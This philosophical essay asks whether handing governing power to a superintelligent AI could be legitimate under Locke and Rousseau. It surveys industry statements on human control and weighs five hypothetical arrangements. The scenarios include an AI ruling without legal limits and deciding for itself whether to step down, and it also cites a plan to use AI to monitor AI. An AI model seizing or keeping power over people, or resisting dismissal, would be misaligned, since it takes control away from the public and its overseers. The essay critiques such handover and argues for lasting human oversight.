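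Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Harvard against resignation to a future in which AI sidelines humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not good. Ball said he rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". He argued that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus expected. He said that if they had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment.

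This is some evidence that capable AI does not immediately displace people, but it is little evidence about a superintelligence. Ball conceded that he might be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones, we might have to abandon many of the basic principles of liberalism. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he adapted from the lecture, Ball (2026) notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

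OpenAI's leaders, however, took a similar position. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen accidentally as well as deliberately. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave a fuller account of their position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would agree on the limits and that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability. According to Sina Finance (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to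 build it.

The limits would be "evolving", which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers a fancy way of saying there are none. That seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only after someone has demonstrated adequate safeguards is still a constraint until then. But it matters who decides when to raise it. If the limit determines whether people could still remove an AI from power, companies that set it among themselves would be deciding a question that belongs to the people. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* includes the principle that human political institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", which suggests that legislatures or voters should make the final decision.

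Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, faced the opposite suspicion when the news site Axios reported on 25 November that a common view inside the company was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this framing uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code already lets it make some decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he or the company favours handover, and Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

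Williams does not believe the denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions a 2025 interview in which Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, expected a "handoff". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz also found a 2023 slide that suggested something similar, but doubts that it received full corporate approval.

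A colleague's interview and an old slide are better evidence of the company's culture than of what Amodei now believes. His beliefs also don't affect whether a handover would be valid, because an AI company has no power to make laws and so can't hand that power over.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Rousseau would object to the word "always", because he thinks a people cannot bind its future will even to a good rule. But a later generation could still withdraw from the Compact if it thought the agreement was a mistake, whereas it could not reverse a permanent handover of power to AI.

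### Five arrangements

Parekh lists Alexander's five visions of AI rule, on a scale that starts from human rule: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Locke and Rousseau would ask of each who makes the laws, who carries them out, how long the arrangement lasts and who can end it. A ruler's title doesn't answer these questions, since Denmark had a king under the absolutist King's Law and has one today under a democratic constitution.

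The first four arrangements below are invented test cases with explicit terms, not versions of Alexander's four milder visions. His terms may be quite different, so the verdicts on these cases are not judgments of his visions. The fifth arrangement, "God", is Alexander's own.

- **Administrator.** An elected parliament makes the laws and an AI carries them out. The AI serves for four years, and parliament can dismiss it sooner.
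- **Elected legislature.** An AI makes all the laws and human officials carry them out. The AI serves for four years, and citizens can vote to dismiss it at any time.
- **Guard.** A country bans a short list of weapons and engineered viruses, and an AI enforces the ban for ever. Nobody can shorten the list or dismiss the AI, but people make and carry out all other laws.
- **Ten-year ruler.** An AI makes and carries out all the laws, with no legal limits. Nobody can dismiss it, but its power lapses after ten years.
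- **God.** An AI makes whatever laws it thinks best and carries them out, with no fixed term and no procedure for ending its rule.

The terms of "God" come from a passage by Alexander that Teslo quotes. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests simply prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks, with some hesitation, that he prefers this vision.

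### An AI that carries out the laws

The administrator is the easiest case. Parliament can appoint it by ordinary statute without breaking the delegate's limit, because parliament still makes the laws and can amend the statute at any time. The appointment also respects the giver's limit if the administrator must follow published laws and people can challenge its decisions in court. For Rousseau, it would be a government in his sense, commissioned to carry out the laws. He would object to the parliament, whether an AI or human officials did the administering.

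Protecting the right to judge requires more care, because the administrator would run the police and the tax office. Parliament must be able to shut it out of those systems on the day the administrator is dismissed, without its help.

An administrator could also gradually become a lawmaker. Suppose parliament tells it only to provide "adequate" housing. It decides that this means 30 square metres a person, that owners of larger flats must divide them, and that those who refuse must pay a fine. The administrator has then written the housing law. Locke could still call it subordinate as long as parliament could overrule it and sometimes did. Rousseau would say that rules binding every owner are laws, and that only the citizens can make them.

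Parliament would need to know how far this had gone. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants governments to receive reports on how much AI companies have automated their own development work. A parliament could ask its ministries for similar figures, such as how many rules the AI had written in the past year and how many of them officials had changed.

### An AI legislature that voters can dismiss

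Locke and Rousseau disagree most clearly about the proposal for an elected AI legislature. Locke lets a community give lawmaking power to whomever it likes, for life or for a limited time, so citizens may give it to an AI for four years. Parliament could not transfer that power by statute, because doing so would break the delegate's limit. The giver's limit would also require standing laws, independent judges and consent to taxes.

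It is harder to judge whether the people have consented to taxes here than under a permanent ruler. Locke accepts the consent of the people's chosen representatives, and voters would have chosen this AI and could soon replace it. But he trusted representatives partly because they would go home and pay the taxes they had voted for, which an AI would not do. A safer constitution would require the citizens or a human assembly to approve taxes separately.

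The elected legislature satisfies Locke's right to judge better than most governments do. Citizens can dismiss it without proving that it has broken their trust, and humans count the votes and command the police.

Rousseau's argument about the will might allow it too, since citizens have not given their power away for good, though he would also want them to be able to strike down individual laws. But his argument about representation still rules it out, because he doesn't count anything as a law unless the citizens have ratified it, even if they can dismiss whoever wrote it.

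Suppose the AI caps rents in March and voters dismiss it in October. According to Locke, the cap bound landlords from March and would normally stay in force after October until the next legislature repealed it, because removing a lawmaker does not cancel the laws it rightfully made. For Rousseau, the cap was never a law. A landlord who charged more in June might have to pay a fine, but he would not have violated any duty to his fellow citizens.

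In section 212 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke calls the legislative the "soul" that gives a commonwealth its form, life and unity. Even so, he thinks a people can appoint someone else to make its laws and remain a people. Rousseau disagrees because he thinks making laws together is what makes them a people.

Most citizens of a democracy will side with Locke, but the speed of an AI legislature would strengthen Rousseau's case. A parliament takes months to pass a major bill, so voters usually hear about it in time to object. An AI could rewrite a country's laws on property, marriage and policing in one afternoon. Voters could dismiss it the next week, but by then people might have sold houses or gone to prison under the new laws.

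A compulsory delay before each law took effect would restore some of that protection, especially if citizens could use the time to demand a vote. Rousseau would be closer to accepting this version. An AI legislature with detailed instructions from the voters might also meet the lower standard he set for deputies in Poland, but one free to make whatever laws it judged best would not.

### An AI that guards a permanent ban

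Rousseau rejects the guard even though it does far less than the elected legislature. The guard makes no laws, so it is consistent with the representation argument, provided the citizens adopted the ban themselves and the list is exact. But it conflicts with the will argument because nobody can ever repeal the ban, so the people would have promised to want tomorrow what it wants today.

Locke is more willing to accept the guard, because a published list is a standing law and nobody in the state of nature has a right to threaten his neighbours with a plague. He would still want courts for people who thought the guard had wrongly raided their laboratory. He would also treat the clause against dismissal as void if the guard abused its power. Parliament could not set up such a guard on its own, because this would take part of the lawmaking power from every later parliament.

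The list would become outdated as technology changed. If a chemist invented a new nerve agent that wasn't on it, the guard would have no authority to act. The constitution could let the guard ban anything comparably dangerous, but then the guard would be making law, and both of Rousseau's arguments would apply. Letting the citizens add to the list would be safer, but if they could never remove anything, the will argument would still count against the arrangement.

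Supporters have a serious reason for wanting the guard to be permanent. If citizens could switch it off, a general or a terrorist might find a way to do the same. But if nobody could switch it off, the people would have no effective way to remove it after a breach of trust.

A slow procedure could reduce this conflict. The guard might stand down only after two public votes a year apart, with several separate bodies counting the ballots. A terrorist could not easily fake that, and the people would have the means of removal that Locke's theory requires. Rousseau objects to the ban's permanence, so he could accept the delay if the same votes could also repeal the ban.

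### An AI that rules for ten years

Limiting the superintelligence's rule to ten years does little to help the proposal pass these tests. Locke argues that people cannot give away more power than they have, which rules out a grant of power without legal limits, however short. Rousseau argues that laws are void unless the people ratify them in person, and from the first day of this rule the citizens would ratify nothing. He also argues that a people that promises simply to obey ceases to be a people, and these citizens would have made that promise for ten years. Even the dictator he allowed in emergencies could not make laws.

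The right to judge would invalidate the clause against early dismissal wherever that clause protected a ruler that had broken its trust, but it would not invalidate the whole grant.

The time limit does have one advantage. If the ruler stayed in office after the tenth year, nobody would have to prove that it had governed badly. Locke says that power given for a set time returns to the society when the time is up, so any official who went on obeying the ruler would be serving a usurper. But this helps only if the term really ends. Julius Caesar became dictator of Rome for ten years in 46 BC, and less than two years later he became dictator for life.

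### "God"

The most obvious objection to Alexander's "God" is that an all-powerful ruler might be cruel or selfish. He answers it by recommending "God" only after people have satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, but suppose someone did.

The proposal still doesn't say who would give the instruction. If an engineer at an AI company typed it, no people would have authorized anything. A parliament would have no better right to give it, because of the delegate's limit. The voters of a single country couldn't give it either, since Alexander wants the AI to arrange the world. (Zhou quotes the instruction with "universe" in place of "world".) Each people would have to agree for itself, or all of them would first have to become one people.

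Even then, the giver's limit would rule out the grant. An AI that arranges things as it sees fit may intend to treat everyone well, but it doesn't have to obey any standing law.

The right to judge is just as hard to satisfy, because under Alexander's proposal people judge the AI once, before they give it power. Locke's trustee must remain answerable for as long as he holds the trust. A woman may make her grandson's uncle a trustee after carefully checking his character, but she cannot reasonably stop anyone from examining the accounts afterwards.

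A defender could argue that a fully aligned AI would step down if people asked it to, and this might be true and would make the arrangement far less frightening. But the AI would still decide whether to comply, because its instruction is to do what it thinks best. People could instead instruct it to obey a request to stop, but that would be a different proposal, which reserves the most important decision to them.

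Rousseau's two arguments clearly rule out "God" as well, because the people would give up lawmaking altogether. The AI might decide that self-government was best for the world and set up assemblies for people. They would then make their own laws, but only as long as the AI still thought this was best. The assemblies would belong to the people only if the AI gave up the power to close them.

### The results

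In the table, "on conditions" means that the argument would allow the arrangement with the safeguards described above, as long as they left its main features in place. The table does not cover a guard whose ban the citizens could repeal, because that guard would no longer be permanent.

| | Delegate's limit | Giver's limit | Right to judge | Will argument | Representation argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
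| Administrator | Allowed | Allowed | On conditions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Elected legislature | On conditions | On conditions | Allowed | On conditions | Forbidden |
| Guard | On conditions | On conditions | On conditions | Forbidden | On conditions |
| Ten-year ruler | On conditions | Forbidden | On conditions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| God | On conditions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

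For Locke, an arrangement is valid only if it passes the tests from all three of his arguments. For Rousseau, it must pass the tests from both of his. Locke would therefore accept the administrator, the elected legislature and the guard, with the right safeguards. Of these five, Rousseau would accept only the administrator, and only if the citizens themselves made the laws it administers. He could also accept a modified guard whose ban the citizens could repeal.

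The delegate's limit forbids none of the five proposals outright, because it requires only that the people, not their parliament, grant the power. But in practice a government or a company would be much more likely than a people to hand over power, and the limit would then rule out every arrangement in the table except the administrator.

### Whether the safeguards would last

Mowshowitz objects to all such safeguards. He agrees that almost nobody wants handover, and he thinks most AI companies know this. But in his view, every alternative he has seen involves something worse or is too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He says the companies have no better plan than to talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the details later.

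Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will lose control on the present path. His plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

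If Mowshowitz is right, it may be impossible to guarantee rule "on conditions." Human officials would carry out the elected legislature's laws at first, but they might soon use AI because it would be faster and cheaper. An OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes says organizations end up handing more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever they set out to do. After twenty years, the same system might be writing the laws, enforcing them and advising voters on whether to keep it. The constitution would not have changed, but the right to dismiss the legislature would give voters little control.

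Mowshowitz may be too pessimistic about this, since countries do keep some inefficient safeguards for a long time. Courts still use juries, for example, although judges could decide cases more quickly. But people have never had to maintain such a safeguard against a system far more capable than all of them, so the record of human institutions offers only limited reassurance.

His objection does not make handover legitimate. The best of several bad options may be the wise choice, but that doesn't give anyone a right to impose it. The objection does change when a people has to decide. If building a superintelligence leads almost inevitably to its rule, whoever decides to build it is in effect choosing the lawmaker, and under Locke's theory that choice belongs to the people. A company that built one without asking the people could not excuse itself later by saying it had never intended a handover.

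### Changing the referendum one term at a time

The referendum described at the start gives a superintelligence final authority over all laws, permanently, with no later vote. The citizens themselves make the grant, so the limit on delegates does not apply. Four of the grant's terms could change: how long it lasts, what it covers, whether the people can end it, and whether the superintelligence must govern by standing laws.

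Limiting a superintelligence's rule to ten years would not make the grant of power valid for either Locke or Rousseau. Its power would still be arbitrary in Locke's sense, and the citizens would still have no part in making laws until the term ended.

If the permanent grant instead covered only weapons and epidemics, Locke would see an improvement, because the superintelligence could no longer tax people or abolish their courts. But nothing would limit how it used its remaining power. It could quarantine one family and exempt their neighbours, or punish people for having owned a chemical before it was banned. Locke would still call that arbitrary. Rousseau would object to the people alienating any part of their lawmaking power, however small.

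A right to end the grant makes the most difference to Rousseau's position. If the citizens can dismiss the superintelligence whenever they like, they have not given their power away, and the grant is compatible with the will argument as long as they can also reject particular laws. The grant still conflicts with the representation argument. The right to end it barely changes Locke's position, because that right would satisfy the right to judge but not the giver's limit.

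The standing laws are decisive for Locke. The giver's limit would allow the grant, even though it was permanent, if these laws came with the independent courts and the consent to taxes that he also requires, and if the superintelligence could not change these rules. The ban on later votes would be void if the superintelligence broke its trust, but the rest of the grant could stand without it. The superintelligence would lose the final say over the rules that bind it, which reduces its scope a little, but it could still overrule the citizens and their assembly on most other matters. Locke would therefore have accepted a form of superintelligent rule.

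The four changes, alone or together, would not make the grant valid for Rousseau. The laws would be public and fair, and courts would apply them properly, but the superintelligence would still make the laws, and Rousseau's argument against representation would still apply.

A reader who thinks Rousseau too strict about parliaments can apply the less strict standard he set for Poland. A grant might meet it by combining a short term, detailed instructions from the voters and a right to dismiss the superintelligence at any time. *The Social Contract* requires a fifth change to the referendum, so that no law takes effect until the citizens have voted for it. The superintelligence could then draft every law, but it could not override anyone who voted against its drafts, so it would no longer rule.
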